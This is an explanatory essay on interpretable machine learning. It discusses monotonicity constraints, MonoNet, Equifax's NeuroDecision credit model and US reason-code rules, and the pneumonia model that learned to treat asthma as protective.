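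The guarantee that monotonicity provides is the best evidence for the structural definition. Someone who knows only that a model is monotonic can determine with a few queries which facts were enough for a decision, while someone with a complete record of how a network computes its output may still be unable to.

This advantage requires monotonicity in every input, so a model that satisfies only the debt rule does not have it. Marques-Silva and colleagues conjectured that full monotonicity is necessary for explanations to be tractable. The advantage also does not extend to finding the smallest sufficient set. Gupta and Manoj imagine a model that rejects anyone with fewer than 10 favourable facts out of 20 and accepts anyone with more than 10. Among applicants with exactly 10, it accepts only those with one secret combination. For someone with all 20 facts in her favour, any 11 are sufficient,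 but the smallest sufficient set is the secret 10. Finding it with better than even odds takes at least 92,378 queries, half the number of possible combinations of 10 facts.

Sufficiency may also be too strict a standard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes a common criticism that sets which must guarantee a decision in every conceivable case can become too large to be informative. Many researchers now ask only that a set preserve the decision with some high probability. In the earlier example, a = 9 alone secures acceptance unless b + c is below 2. If b and c are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, that happens 2% of the time, so {a} is 98% sufficient. {a} is a shorter and arguably better explanation than {a, b} or {a, c}, but the 98% figure depends on assumptions about other applicants. Such sets can also be harder to find.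 According to the paper, computing even a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees, while the strict version is easy.

### Counting monotonic functions

We can see how much monotonicity tells us about a whole model, rather than a single decision, by counting the models that satisfy it. With two yes/no inputs, a and b, and a yes/no output, there are 16 possible functions. Six of them are monotonic: always no, always yes, a, b, "a and b", and "a or b".

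The number of monotonic functions of n yes/no inputs is called a Dedekind number, after Richard Dedekind, who studied the problem in 1897. Mathematicians know the exact values only up to nine inputs. Fihman, Van Hirtum and Plessl (2026) list these values in *Statistical Estimation of higher Dedekind Numbers* and estimate the next six.

| Inputs | All yes/no functions | Monotonic functions |
|---|---|---|
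| 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 168 |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7,828,354 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁴¹ |
| 15 | 1.4 × 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ | about 3.8 × 10¹⁹⁵³ |

Only about one in 5 × 10¹¹² functions of nine inputs is monotonic. But an auditor who knows that a nine-input model is monotonic still has 2.9 × 10⁴¹ possible functions to consider.

No one knows exactly how many monotonic functions of 20 inputs there are, but a simple argument gives a lower bound. Park (2025) sets it out for any number of inputs in *Asymptotic enumeration via graph containers and entropy*. There are 184,756 combinations in which exactly 10 of the 20 facts are favourable. Moving from one of these to another makes at least one fact better and at least one worse, so monotonicity doesn't constrain how their verdicts compare. We can therefore choose yes or no freely for each of them, then answer no whenever fewer than 10 facts are favourable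 and yes whenever more than 10 are. The result is always monotonic, so there are at least 2¹⁸⁴⁷⁵⁶ monotonic functions.

There are fewer than 2ᵐ strings shorter than m bits, and each can describe only one function, so at most 1 in 1,024 of the monotonic functions can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than 184,756 bits. A typical one therefore needs about 184,756 bits or more in any notation, which would take at least about 51 hours to read aloud at one bit per second.

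This bound is close to the true value. Daniel Kleitman proved in 1969 that, for large n, the middle combinations account for nearly all of the required bits. Aleksej Korshunov published a more precise formula in 1981, which gives a total of about 184,995 bits for 20 inputs. An arbitrary function of 20 inputs needs 1,048,576 bits, one for each combination, so monotonicity shortens the description by about 82%.

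Most monotonic classifiers are still largely arbitrary. Fihman and colleagues report that in a typical monotonic function with more than nine inputs, nearly all verdicts below the middle are no and nearly all above it are yes. With 20 inputs, such a model mostly counts the favourable facts, but when exactly 10 are favourable, it needs a long table of unrelated verdicts. The rule "accept if at least 10 facts are favourable" is also monotonic and takes one line, so monotonicity does not guarantee that a classifier has a short description.

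The argument does not show that trained monotonic models are this irregular, because training does not pick functions at random and might well produce a simple one. A linear model of 20 inputs, with every weight positive and each number stored in 32 bits, takes only 672 bits, though it is simple because it is linear rather than because it is monotonic.

Advocates of the structural definition can reply that they would not rely on monotonicity alone. Rudin combines constraints, which seems right given the count. There are 4,845 ways to choose four inputs out of 20, and 168 monotonic functions of any four. A monotonic function that uses at most four of the 20 inputs therefore takes no more than 20 bits to describe. The description is short mainly because of sparsity, since 29 bits would be enough even without monotonicity.

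### MonoNet's hidden features

A network that is monotonic in its raw inputs cannot represent the age tree. To avoid such restrictions, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez applied the constraint to only part of their network, MonoNet. Unconstrained layers first turn the inputs into a few hidden features, and the layers from those features to the output must be monotonic. In most of their tests, the layers after the input had 64, 64, 3, 64 and 1 units, and the three units in the middle were the features that people were supposed to interpret.

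Each unit in an ordinary layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a function σ that never decreases. Raising an incoming value can lower the unit's output only if that value's weight is negative. MonoNet's constrained layers use exp(w) in place of each weight w. Training can set w to any number, but exp(w) is always positive. For example, w = −2 gives 0.14 and w = 1 gives 2.72. A stack of these layers is increasing in every feature, for the same reason as the network of Krasnov and colleagues.

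Some features should count against an outcome, however. MonoNet therefore multiplies each feature hᵢ by a number αᵢ before the monotonic layers, and multiplies each result by a number βⱼ afterwards to give the output yⱼ. If tildes mark the values inside the monotonic layers, the chain rule gives

∂yⱼ/∂hᵢ = βⱼ · (∂ỹⱼ/∂h̃ᵢ) · αᵢ.

The middle term is never negative, so the direction of the effect depends only on the sign of αᵢβⱼ. With a single output, training can give each feature either direction by setting the sign of αᵢ.

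With several outputs, the features' directions cannot all be chosen freely, although Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez wrote that each feature could have an arbitrary direction for each output. If β₁ and β₂ have the same sign, every feature moves outputs 1 and 2 in the same direction, and if the signs differ, every feature moves them in opposite directions. The network therefore cannot have one feature that raises the scores of both classes and another that raises one class's score and lowers the other's.

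They compared MonoNet with decision trees and with risk-slim, a method that learns points tables like the sleep apnoea score. The percentages of correct predictions were:

| Data set | Risk-slim | Decision tree | MonoNet (ten runs, ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75.31 | 82.16 | 84.29 ± 0.16 |
| Mammography | 53.61 | 76.29 | 71.65 ± 7.67 |
| Mushrooms | 100.00 | 96.92 | 96.01 ± 0.65 |
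| Breast cancer | 84.06 | 94.20 | 95.79 ± 2.19 |
| Bank | 61.30 | 57.49 | 63.05 ± 1.41 |

MonoNet had the highest average on three of the five, but only its lead on the income data is large compared with the variation between runs. On tasks like these, there is little reason to accept a network whose features still need interpreting. Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues (2023) conceded this in a later paper with the same short title, *MonoNet*, but saw more use for such a network on harder problems. On each of six sets of small medical images, however, it was 0.2 to 14 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-18, a standard image network.

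Their main example was a network that sorted immune cells into 20 types, using the amounts of 13 proteins on each cell's surface. It had eight interpretable features and was right 90.2% of the time. A decision tree limited to five levels reached 88.85% accuracy, and an unrestricted tree, which grew to 17 levels, reached 99.59%.

Monotonicity constrains how each class's score changes with a feature, but not which class has the highest score. Nguyen and colleagues infer that a higher value of the fourth feature makes this network more likely to predict immature B cells, because the score for that type rises with the feature. But because the signs depend on αᵢβⱼ, at least 10 of the 20 cell types must share the same direction for every feature, and raising the fourth feature could raise another type's score more. If two classes have the scores h and 2h − 1, for example, both rise with h, but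 the prediction switches from the first class to the second as h passes 1.

### What the constraint adds

Knowing how the output depends on a hidden feature is of little use without knowing what the feature represents. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez ranked people in the income data by each feature and compared the top and bottom of each ranking. For one feature, the people at the top were mostly women who had never married, and those at the bottom were mostly married men. The predicted chance of earning more than $50,000 fell as this feature rose. The later paper used three methods on the cell network: comparing the most and least activating cells, measuring each protein's contribution with Shapley values, and inferring a causal graph. For the fourth feature, all three agreed on only two proteins, CD3 and CD19.

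These are post hoc explanations of the kind Rudin opposes, but they apply only to the unconstrained layers. Nguyen and colleagues expected them to be more faithful for part of a network than for all of it. The guarantee still covers only changes to the hidden features, so it doesn't cover what would happen if the input were different. In a test on handwritten digits, the 2019 paper traced a misread 5 back through the monotonic layers to one region of the image. It warned that changing the image there would have unpredictable results, because the output was not monotonic in the image itself.

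The constraint also doesn't exclude any ordinary network. The last layer of a standard network with one output computes σ(w₁h₁ + … + wₘhₘ + b), which rises with each hidden value whose weight is positive and falls with each one whose weight is negative, so the output is already monotonic in the layer before. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez pointed this out to show that MonoNet could learn anything an ordinary network could. The same fact counts against defining a model as transparent whenever its output is monotonic in some hidden layer, because nearly every neural network would then qualify.

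MonoNet's developers say it is useful when a task has features with a non-linear but monotonic relation to the output. An ordinary last layer can only add up its features before applying σ, whereas MonoNet can combine them in more complicated ways and still preserve the direction of each feature's effect. It might therefore need only a few meaningful features where an ordinary network would need many. But nothing in the training ensures this. The unconstrained layers could compute the entire score as a single feature, which the monotonic layers would then pass on.

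To check for this in the cell network, Nguyen and colleagues grouped the cells by their activations at each layer and measured how well the groups matched the network's predictions. The match was poorest at the interpretable layer and improved through the monotonic layers. It would have stayed the same if those layers had only copied their input. The monotonic layers can't have added information about the cells, since their only input is the eight features, but they separated the types more clearly, so they did part of the classification.

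The constraint made part of that network's computation easier to reason about, but it left the step from proteins to features as opaque as in any other network. Similarly, in the income model, a person can be certain that the prediction falls as the feature for unmarried women rises, but not that the prediction would rise if one of those women married.

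## Equifax's monotonic neural network for credit scoring

MonoNet guarantees the direction of an effect only for its hidden features, but a lender needs that guarantee for the facts in a customer's file. Equifax, a company that keeps credit records and sells scores to lenders, offers it with NeuroDecision, a patented neural network whose score is monotonic in every input. In its conference slides, *Explainable AI in Practice*, Equifax argues that explainable scores come from consistent effects. A traditional scorecard gives every customer the same number of points for the same answer. Equifax, like MonoNet's developers, lets the size of an effect vary between customers but not its direction. Its standard is close to a pure form of the structural definition of transparency.

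### Why US lenders must give reasons

In the United States, the requirement to explain credit refusals comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender has 30 days after a consumer completes an application to tell her its decision. If it refuses her, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, notes that the lender can't merely cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

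The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains in its official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually scored and can't leave out a principal one. If "age of automobile" was a principal factor, for example, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her credit. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The rule sets no number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that hurt the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them.

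These rules require neither kind of transparency. A lender doesn't have to reveal how its model works or guarantee that any input always moves the score in the same direction. But it does have to know which factors mattered most, which is hard to determine with a neural network.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in a final rule published on April 22, 2026. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), calls it the most significant change since the regulation began. The rule took effect on July 21, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Lenders are no longer liable under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for practices that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.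 The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule destroys the CFPB's fair-lending enforcement. None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons, which still applied in late 2026.

### Every path from an input to the score

In a neural network, each input affects the score through many hidden units. Equifax calls each chain of connections from an input to the score a path, and finds its sign by multiplying the weights along it. Two negative weights make a positive path. For example, if a hidden unit's value falls as income rises, and the score rises as that unit's value falls, then higher income raises the score along that path.

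Equifax's *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment*, a patent with a first filing in 2015, shows how the paths combine. With one hidden layer, the effect of a small change in input Xᵢ on the score P is

∂P/∂Xᵢ = s · Σⱼ βᵢⱼ δⱼ sⱼ,

where βᵢⱼ is the weight from the input to hidden unit j and δⱼ is the weight from that unit to the score. The factors s and sⱼ are the slopes of the S-shaped curves that the output and the hidden units apply. The slopes are always positive, but they vary with the applicant's other inputs.

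Suppose an input has two paths, with weight products of 2 and −1. If both hidden units have a slope of 0.2 for some applicant, the sum is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and raising the input raises her score. For another applicant, the first unit may be on a flatter part of its curve, with a slope of 0.05, while the second unit's slope is still 0.2. The sum is then 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and raising the input lowers his score.

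Equifax has described two ways to prevent this. In the patent, analysts look at how each input relates to repayment in the data, then train a network and compute the derivative for the consumers in the sample. If an input's effect has the wrong sign, they remove the input or change the number of hidden units, and try again. A network with one hidden unit is always monotonic, because each input has only one path to the output.

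The method in Equifax's slides adds a penalty during training that pushes negative paths towards zero. If none remain, every term in the sum has the same sign, so the score is monotonic for every possible applicant, and anyone who has the weights can verify this. The first method is less restrictive because it allows negative paths as long as the positive ones outweigh them, but it shows monotonicity only for the cases that someone has checked. To verify the stricter condition in a network with 30 inputs and 10 hidden units, an auditor only has to check the signs of 300 paths. As with MonoNet's positive weights, she does not need to know what any hidden unit represents.

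The guarantee applies to the inputs Equifax prepares, which can differ from the facts a customer would recognise. In UK data, people who use around 10% to 20% of their credit card limit default least often, and people who use less or more than that default more often. Equifax therefore splits utilisation u, the percentage of the limit used, into two inputs, min(u, 10) and max(u, 10). A customer who uses half her limit has the values 10 and 50, and one who uses none of it has 0 and 10. Risk falls as the first input rises and rises with the second, so the network is monotonic in both inputs but not in utilisation. If the first customer pays off part of her balance, her score rises until she reaches 10% utilisation, but it may fall if she pays off the rest.

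### Points below maximum

Lenders have long produced reason codes with a method called points below maximum. It starts from an imaginary applicant with the best possible value on every input. For each input in turn, the lender replaces the best value with the real applicant's value, leaves the others at their best, and records how far the score drops:

points lost on input i = f(best₁, …, bestᵢ, …, bestₙ) − f(best₁, …, xᵢ, …, bestₙ).

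The inputs with the largest losses become the reasons. In a linear scorecard, an input's loss is its weight times its distance from the best value. If each year of credit history is worth 5 points, up to 20 years, someone with 8 years loses 60 points.

The best value of an input is easy to find in a linear model but not in an unconstrained network, where it may depend on the other inputs. Equifax's patent describes finding the highest possible score for each of millions of consumers as computationally intractable. In a monotonic network, the best value of every input is at one end of its range, and that end is the same for every consumer. A lender with a 30-input model can therefore compute the top score once and then run the model only 30 more times for each applicant. The reasons for a decision come from the model that made it, and nobody has to interpret its hidden units.

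The CFPB's interpretation describes two other methods, which replace the maximum with an average. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results, but results can differ even for a simple scorecard. Suppose that length of credit history is worth up to 100 points, the average applicant gets 40 and one applicant gets 30. Card utilisation is worth up to 60 points, the average is 55 and she gets 20. She is 70 points below the maximum on history and 40 below it on utilisation, so history is the first reason. If the lender uses the average instead, she is 10 points below on history and 35 below on utilisation, so utilisation comes first.

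### Equifax's 2021 comparison

In 2021, McBurnett, Turner and four other Equifax employees tested these ideas on the company's data in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*. They first asked whether a simpler model could provide the reasons for a network's decisions. To find out, they built a 30-input NeuroDecision model to predict whether a US consumer would fall at least 120 days behind on any loan within two years. They then fitted a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, to the same inputs.

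The two models often gave the same person different scores. Among consumers whom NeuroDecision scored at 400, the logistic model's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The reasons given for the scores differed even more, with 95% of consumers getting a different list from each model. One consumer lost the most points in NeuroDecision for the number of debts she had in collection, but the logistic model listed card utilisation as the main reason for her score. Utilisation was not among NeuroDecision's top four reasons, so she might have paid down her cards for little benefit. Another consumer's two lists had no reasons in common.

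The 95% figure includes lists with the same reasons in a different order. The stand-in was also weak because it estimated default directly, whereas a model built to explain a network would usually learn to reproduce its scores. The result still supports Rudin's argument against explaining one model with another, a practice McBurnett and colleagues rejected outright. US rules also support their conclusion, because the reasons must relate to the factors that the lender actually scored.

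The second test compared how NeuroDecision and an unconstrained network used the same 56 inputs to predict serious arrears on car loans to people with poor credit. The researchers took a real consumer's file and varied one input at a time while keeping the others fixed. NeuroDecision's score fell steadily the longer it had been since the consumer last paid an instalment loan as agreed, while the unconstrained network's score rose and then fell. The unconstrained network's score also rose with the consumer's total past-due debt, so an applicant who asked how to improve her score could have been told to increase that debt.

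McBurnett and colleagues also report that 99.79% of the unconstrained network's reason lists differed from NeuroDecision's. This is weaker evidence than the curves, because two models that score people differently should also give them different reasons. Even a curve with an unexpected direction doesn't necessarily mean that the network predicts badly. The researchers attribute the result on past-due amounts to correlations among the inputs. For instance, among people with the same number of late accounts, someone with a larger overdue sum could have larger loans because earlier lenders judged them more creditworthy. The network might then be predicting well, but its reason would still be terrible advice for the applicant.

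McBurnett and colleagues also tried SHAP, which divides the difference between a person's score and a reference score among the inputs. If the reference is the average score, some inputs have positive values and others negative ones, and they think such a list can't easily explain a refusal. If the reference is the maximum score, every value for a monotonic model is negative or zero, so the inputs can be ranked by how many points each one lost. The second approach failed for an unconstrained XGBoost model, a large collection of decision trees, which they trained on loans from a European lender. Some customers scored higher than the applicant who was supposed to have the maximum score, and for one of them, a larger loan payment relative to income raised the score. The XGBoost model predicted defaults only slightly better than NeuroDecision. Its Gini coefficient was 0.424, compared with 0.421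 for NeuroDecision, where 0 means a random ranking and 1 a perfect one.

McBurnett and colleagues conclude that "it is how the model is built that allows it to be explained," and that the explanation method matters less. Their evidence supports this for the direction of each reason. Their claim that a monotonic model always gives consumers logical information they can act on goes beyond this evidence.

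### The test on Sabadell's loans

Equifax tested NeuroDecision again in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out financial technology under the eye of a public authority. Sabadell, one of the country's largest banks, supplied three years of data on pre-approved consumer loans, and the Bank of Spain supervised the project. Equifax built the models, which predicted default within 12 months, and finished in March 2022. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) gives these improvements over logistic regression on loans from a later period than the training data:

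| Model | Monotonic? | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 3.5% |
| Monotonic XGBoost | Yes | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision | Yes | 2.0% |
| Ordinary neural networks | No | 1.9% |
| Random forest | No | 1.3% |

The monotonic constraint reduced XGBoost's gain by about a quarter but did not reduce the neural network's. Even with the constraint, XGBoost, which has open-source monotonic versions, outperformed Equifax's own product. Equifax attributes the small gains to a strong logistic model and to data in which the most predictive inputs had nearly linear effects. As in 2021, some unconstrained models gave better scores for bad behaviour, such as more days in default.

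Equifax ran both the 2021 comparison and the Spanish test, and it sells the system they favoured. Not all of its results support its broader claims about accuracy. McBurnett and colleagues write that unconstrained networks did worse than NeuroDecision in every test Equifax had run on later data. But the slides on *Explainable AI in Practice* report a UK test on borrowers with poor credit in which the unconstrained network had a Gini of 31.05 on later data (on a scale of 0 to 100) and the best NeuroDecision model had 30.92. The lender's existing logistic scorecard beat both, with 32.86. Equifax warned that this result might be unreliable. On borrowers with good credit, NeuroDecision led with 56.56, against 55.80 for the scorecard.

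Banco de España was more cautious than Equifax. Equifax quotes it as concluding that monotonic algorithms "can represent an advantage" because they give lenders an alternative to logistic models with a comparable framework for explanation. Its *Supervision Report 2022* describes NeuroDecision's predictive capacity as "potentially superior" to that of traditional methods. Banco de España found added value in most of the projects from the same round, but none that would improve its own supervision. A sandbox test is also not an approval, since taking part does not authorise a company to provide financial services, according to Banco de España's *Controlled testing space (sandbox)*.

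Equifax itself concluded that monotonic models are "always explainable and interpretable", both overall and for each individual decision.

### Reasons that depend on the baseline

A model with two inputs is enough to test that claim. Let score = x · y, which is monotonic when both inputs are between 0 and 1. An applicant with x = 0.5 and y = 0.2 scores 0.1, while an applicant with x = 1 and y = 1 gets the maximum score of 1.

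If we raise one input at a time from her actual values to 1, x adds 0.1 to her score and y adds 0.4. If we instead start from the perfect applicant and lower one input at a time to her values, as points below maximum does, x reduces the score by 0.5 and y by 0.8. So y matters four times as much as x in the first calculation and 1.6 times as much in the second. Both calculations are correct, and monotonicity guarantees that every number has the expected sign, but the size of each reason depends on the baseline.

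These two calculations always put the reasons in the same order when there are two inputs, but may not when there are three. For example, let score = x · y + 0.45z, and suppose the applicant has the same x and y as before and z = 0.

| Method | x | y | z | Order of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost from the maximum | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | y, x, z |
| SHAP, measured from the maximum | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | y, z, x |
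| Points gained from her actual position | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | z, y, x |

SHAP averages the loss on each input over every possible order of lowering the three inputs. The points-below-maximum method ranks z as the least important reason, yet raising z would help this applicant more than raising either of the other inputs. An applicant would gain 0.40 by working on the first reason in her notice and 0.10 by working on the second.

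In an additive model, the points an applicant loses on an input, measured from the maximum score, always equal the points they would gain by improving that input from its actual value to its best one. Lenders who move from a scorecard to a monotonic network keep the fixed direction of each input's effect but lose this equality. Interactions between inputs account for part of the network's advantage over logistic regression, but they also make the two calculations give different reasons for a score.

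NeuroDecision therefore has monotonicity, one of the constraints that make a scorecard transparent, but it is not additive. The version with 56 inputs also fails Lipton's test of simulatability. The claim that monotonic models are always interpretable is true only if interpretability means knowing in which direction each input moves the score.

### Longer and shorter delays

Even the directions can be less reassuring than they seem. A lender would expect a payment 60 days late to count for more than one 30 days late, but this expectation compares two inputs, and ordinary monotonicity concerns one input at a time. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, distinguish three kinds of monotonicity:

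- **Individual monotonicity** is the ordinary kind, as when one more late payment never lowers the predicted risk.
- **Weak pairwise monotonicity** compares two inputs that start at the same value. If a borrower has one recent late payment and one old one, another recent one must add at least as much risk as another old one.
- **Strong pairwise monotonicity** makes the same comparison from any starting values. In criminal justice, for example, one more felony should always raise the predicted risk of reoffending at least as much as one more misdemeanour, however many of each a person already has.

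They tested these on a public credit data set with separate counts of payments that were 30–59, 60–89 and at least 90 days late. An additive model with the first two kinds of monotonicity assigned these contributions to risk:

| Number of late payments | 30–59 days | 60–89 days | 90 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Each column rises, so the model is monotonic in every input. A borrower with one late payment of each length has a total of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. Suppose she leaves the most recent bill unpaid for another month, moving it from the first column to the second. She now has no late payments in the first column, two in the second and one in the third. Her total is 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, so paying later has lowered her predicted risk.

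Individual monotonicity doesn't rule this out because two inputs change at once. The longer delay moves one payment from the 30–59 day count to the 60–89 day count. The decrease in the 30–59 day count lowers the risk by 0.8, but the increase in the 60–89 day count raises it by only 0.3, because a second long delay adds less risk than the first.

Chen and Ye prove that additive models often can't avoid the problem. Strong pairwise monotonicity requires that an extra long delay always add at least as much risk as an extra short one. If extra long delays eventually add no risk, then short delays can't add any in an additive model. A builder who wants both to count must let the inputs interact, giving up additivity to satisfy the monotonicity constraint. Chen and Ye modeled the three counts together and left the rest of the model additive. In the new model, the borrower's risk rises from 3.1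 to 3.2 when she delays. The model also predicted defaults about as well as the additive version and an ordinary neural network.

Changing the inputs would work too. If the lender keeps separate counts of payments at least 30, 60 and 90 days late, a longer delay can raise these counts but never lower them. Individual monotonicity in the new counts then ensures that paying later never helps. The guarantee's meaning for a borrower therefore depends on how the builder defines the inputs, as it did with card utilisation.

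NeuroDecision constrains each input separately, so the constraint alone does not prevent a longer payment delay from raising a score. Equifax's 30-input model included measures of both 30-day and 60-day delinquency, and whether that could happen in this model depends on exactly what each measure counts.

### Using the guarantee without the mechanism

For a lender, the main benefit is that the guarantee can still hold after retraining, even if the new network uses its hidden units completely differently. As long as the new network has no negative paths, the lender can keep the same procedure for producing reasons. The lender still has to choose a baseline, and should do so before knowing which reasons would be convenient.

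Monotonicity gives an applicant some protection against advice that would lower her score. If she improves one listed input and nothing else changes, her score will not fall. McBurnett and colleagues make the stronger claim that her score will always improve if she acts on the listed reasons. But credit inputs rarely change one at a time. For example, someone who opens a second card to reduce her utilisation also adds an inquiry to her file and lowers the average age of her accounts.

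The applicant may not even know which direction is better. NeuroDecision's reasons for all three of the consumers whom McBurnett and colleagues present include the percentage of their accounts held at credit unions. Few people could guess whether to raise or lower it, and US rules don't require the lender to say. She also can't tell from the notice how large a change would be enough. A lender with a fully monotonic model could find out with a few queries, using the contrastive sets described earlier, but it has no duty to do so. (McBurnett and colleagues consider European requirements stricter.)

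A supervisor can check the guarantee without relying on the vendor's description of the model. She can look for negative paths if she has access to the weights, or otherwise take real files, change one input at a time and look for a score that moves the wrong way. One such case would disprove the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

Neither check can show that the required directions are right. The procedure in Equifax's patent derives these directions from trends in past data, then constrains the network to follow them. If a harmful condition looks protective in the data, a network built this way will treat it as protective for everyone.

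## The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

A research project in the mid-1990s trained models to predict whether pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

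*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived.) The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma input, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. The networks might, for instance, have rated pregnant women as low risk because they also received more intensive care. The project chose logistic regression, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

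### One curve for each input

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets with a generalized additive model (GAM). It is additive on the scale of log odds. If p is the probability of death, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆),

where each f is a curve that training fits to one of the 46 inputs. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

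Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a score above zero means higher risk than usual. The baseline β₀ is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Patients under 50 score about −0.27 for age, those around 70 score 0, and those aged 86 score 0.35. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If an 86-year-old scores 1 for her fever and 0 on the remaining curves, her total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% chance of death.

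To capture interactions, Caruana and colleagues added terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. The algorithm first fit the curves for single inputs, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how well they explained the remaining error. It kept ten, for a total of 56 terms. One combines age with cancer and shows a pattern that the age curve alone does not. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

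The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the readable models did no worse than the random forest or boosting. The table doesn't include a neural network, but according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. Much of its lead over logistic regression came from the shapes of the curves. Medical experts had divided inputs such as age into ranges for logistic regression, and giving the GAM with pairs the same ranges lowered its AUC by about 0.01.

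A GAM satisfies the structural definition because it is additive, and it nearly satisfies the mechanistic one because a doctor can look up each score and add them. The computer instead adds the outputs of many small decision trees, averaged over 100 versions of the model. The plotted curves are a shorter way to write the same function, just as ten weights can replace a large linear network.

### What the curves revealed

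The new model also scored asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

Other curves also showed problems with the records. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. Staff had entered 0 for the 91% of patients whose heart rate they had not measured or had assumed to be normal.

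An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma adds to the risk. Either change would probably make the model look less accurate on the test patients, because they received the same intensive care as the training patients. The original term is right for predicting deaths under existing care, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who should get that care.

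### What a monotonic constraint would have done

If the builders had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, they would have blocked the dangerous term, but asthma would then have had no effect on the prediction instead of raising it. In a GAM without pairs, asthma has a single effect, the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". The effect that best fits the data is negative, so training would have set it to zero, the lowest value the constraint allows. The doctors would still have had to specify how much asthma raises the risk without intensive care.

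The constraint might also have moved the effect into another input. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and 4% of the asthmatics die, compared with 12% of the others. Wheezing doesn't affect anyone's risk, but 80 of the asthmatics wheeze, as do 80 of the other 900 patients. An unconstrained model subtracts 8 percentage points for asthma and nothing for wheezing. If the builder rules out a negative effect for asthma, the best remaining model predicts 8% for patients who wheeze, since half of them have asthma, and 11.8% for those who don't.

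Wheezing now looks protective, so a wheezing patient without asthma gets a predicted death risk of 8% instead of 12%, although patients like her never received the intensive care that lowered the asthmatics' death rate. If the builder had instead trained the model freely and then set the asthma effect to zero, everyone would get 12%. The real pneumonia data include both wheezing and chronic lung disease, and either could have taken over asthma's role.

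Caruana describes the same problem in *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion about InterpretML, an open-source package for training such models. If a data set contains two copies of an input and the builder constrains only one, the model can use the other to undo the constraint. The package's official documentation, *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, therefore recommends making a curve monotonic after training. The package does this with isotonic regression, which averages the scores in any stretch that goes the wrong way. Four neighbouring scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, each covering the same number of patients, would become 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The method changes only single curves, so a builder who wants the whole model to be monotonic in an input must also leave out every pair that contains it.

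### Imposing a direction or discovering it

Some users in the GitHub discussion preferred constraints during training. One, who worked in a regulated industry, needed every input to be monotonic. The user pointed out that with a U-shaped curve, a lender could tell applicants that their debt was both too high and too low. Caruana agreed that constraints during training are the best choice when every input needs one, since no unconstrained input is left to counteract them. Even then, other inputs can absorb some of the effect that a constraint blocks. If wheezing were dangerous, a model that could not assign lower risk to asthma might understate the danger of wheezing without breaking a constraint.

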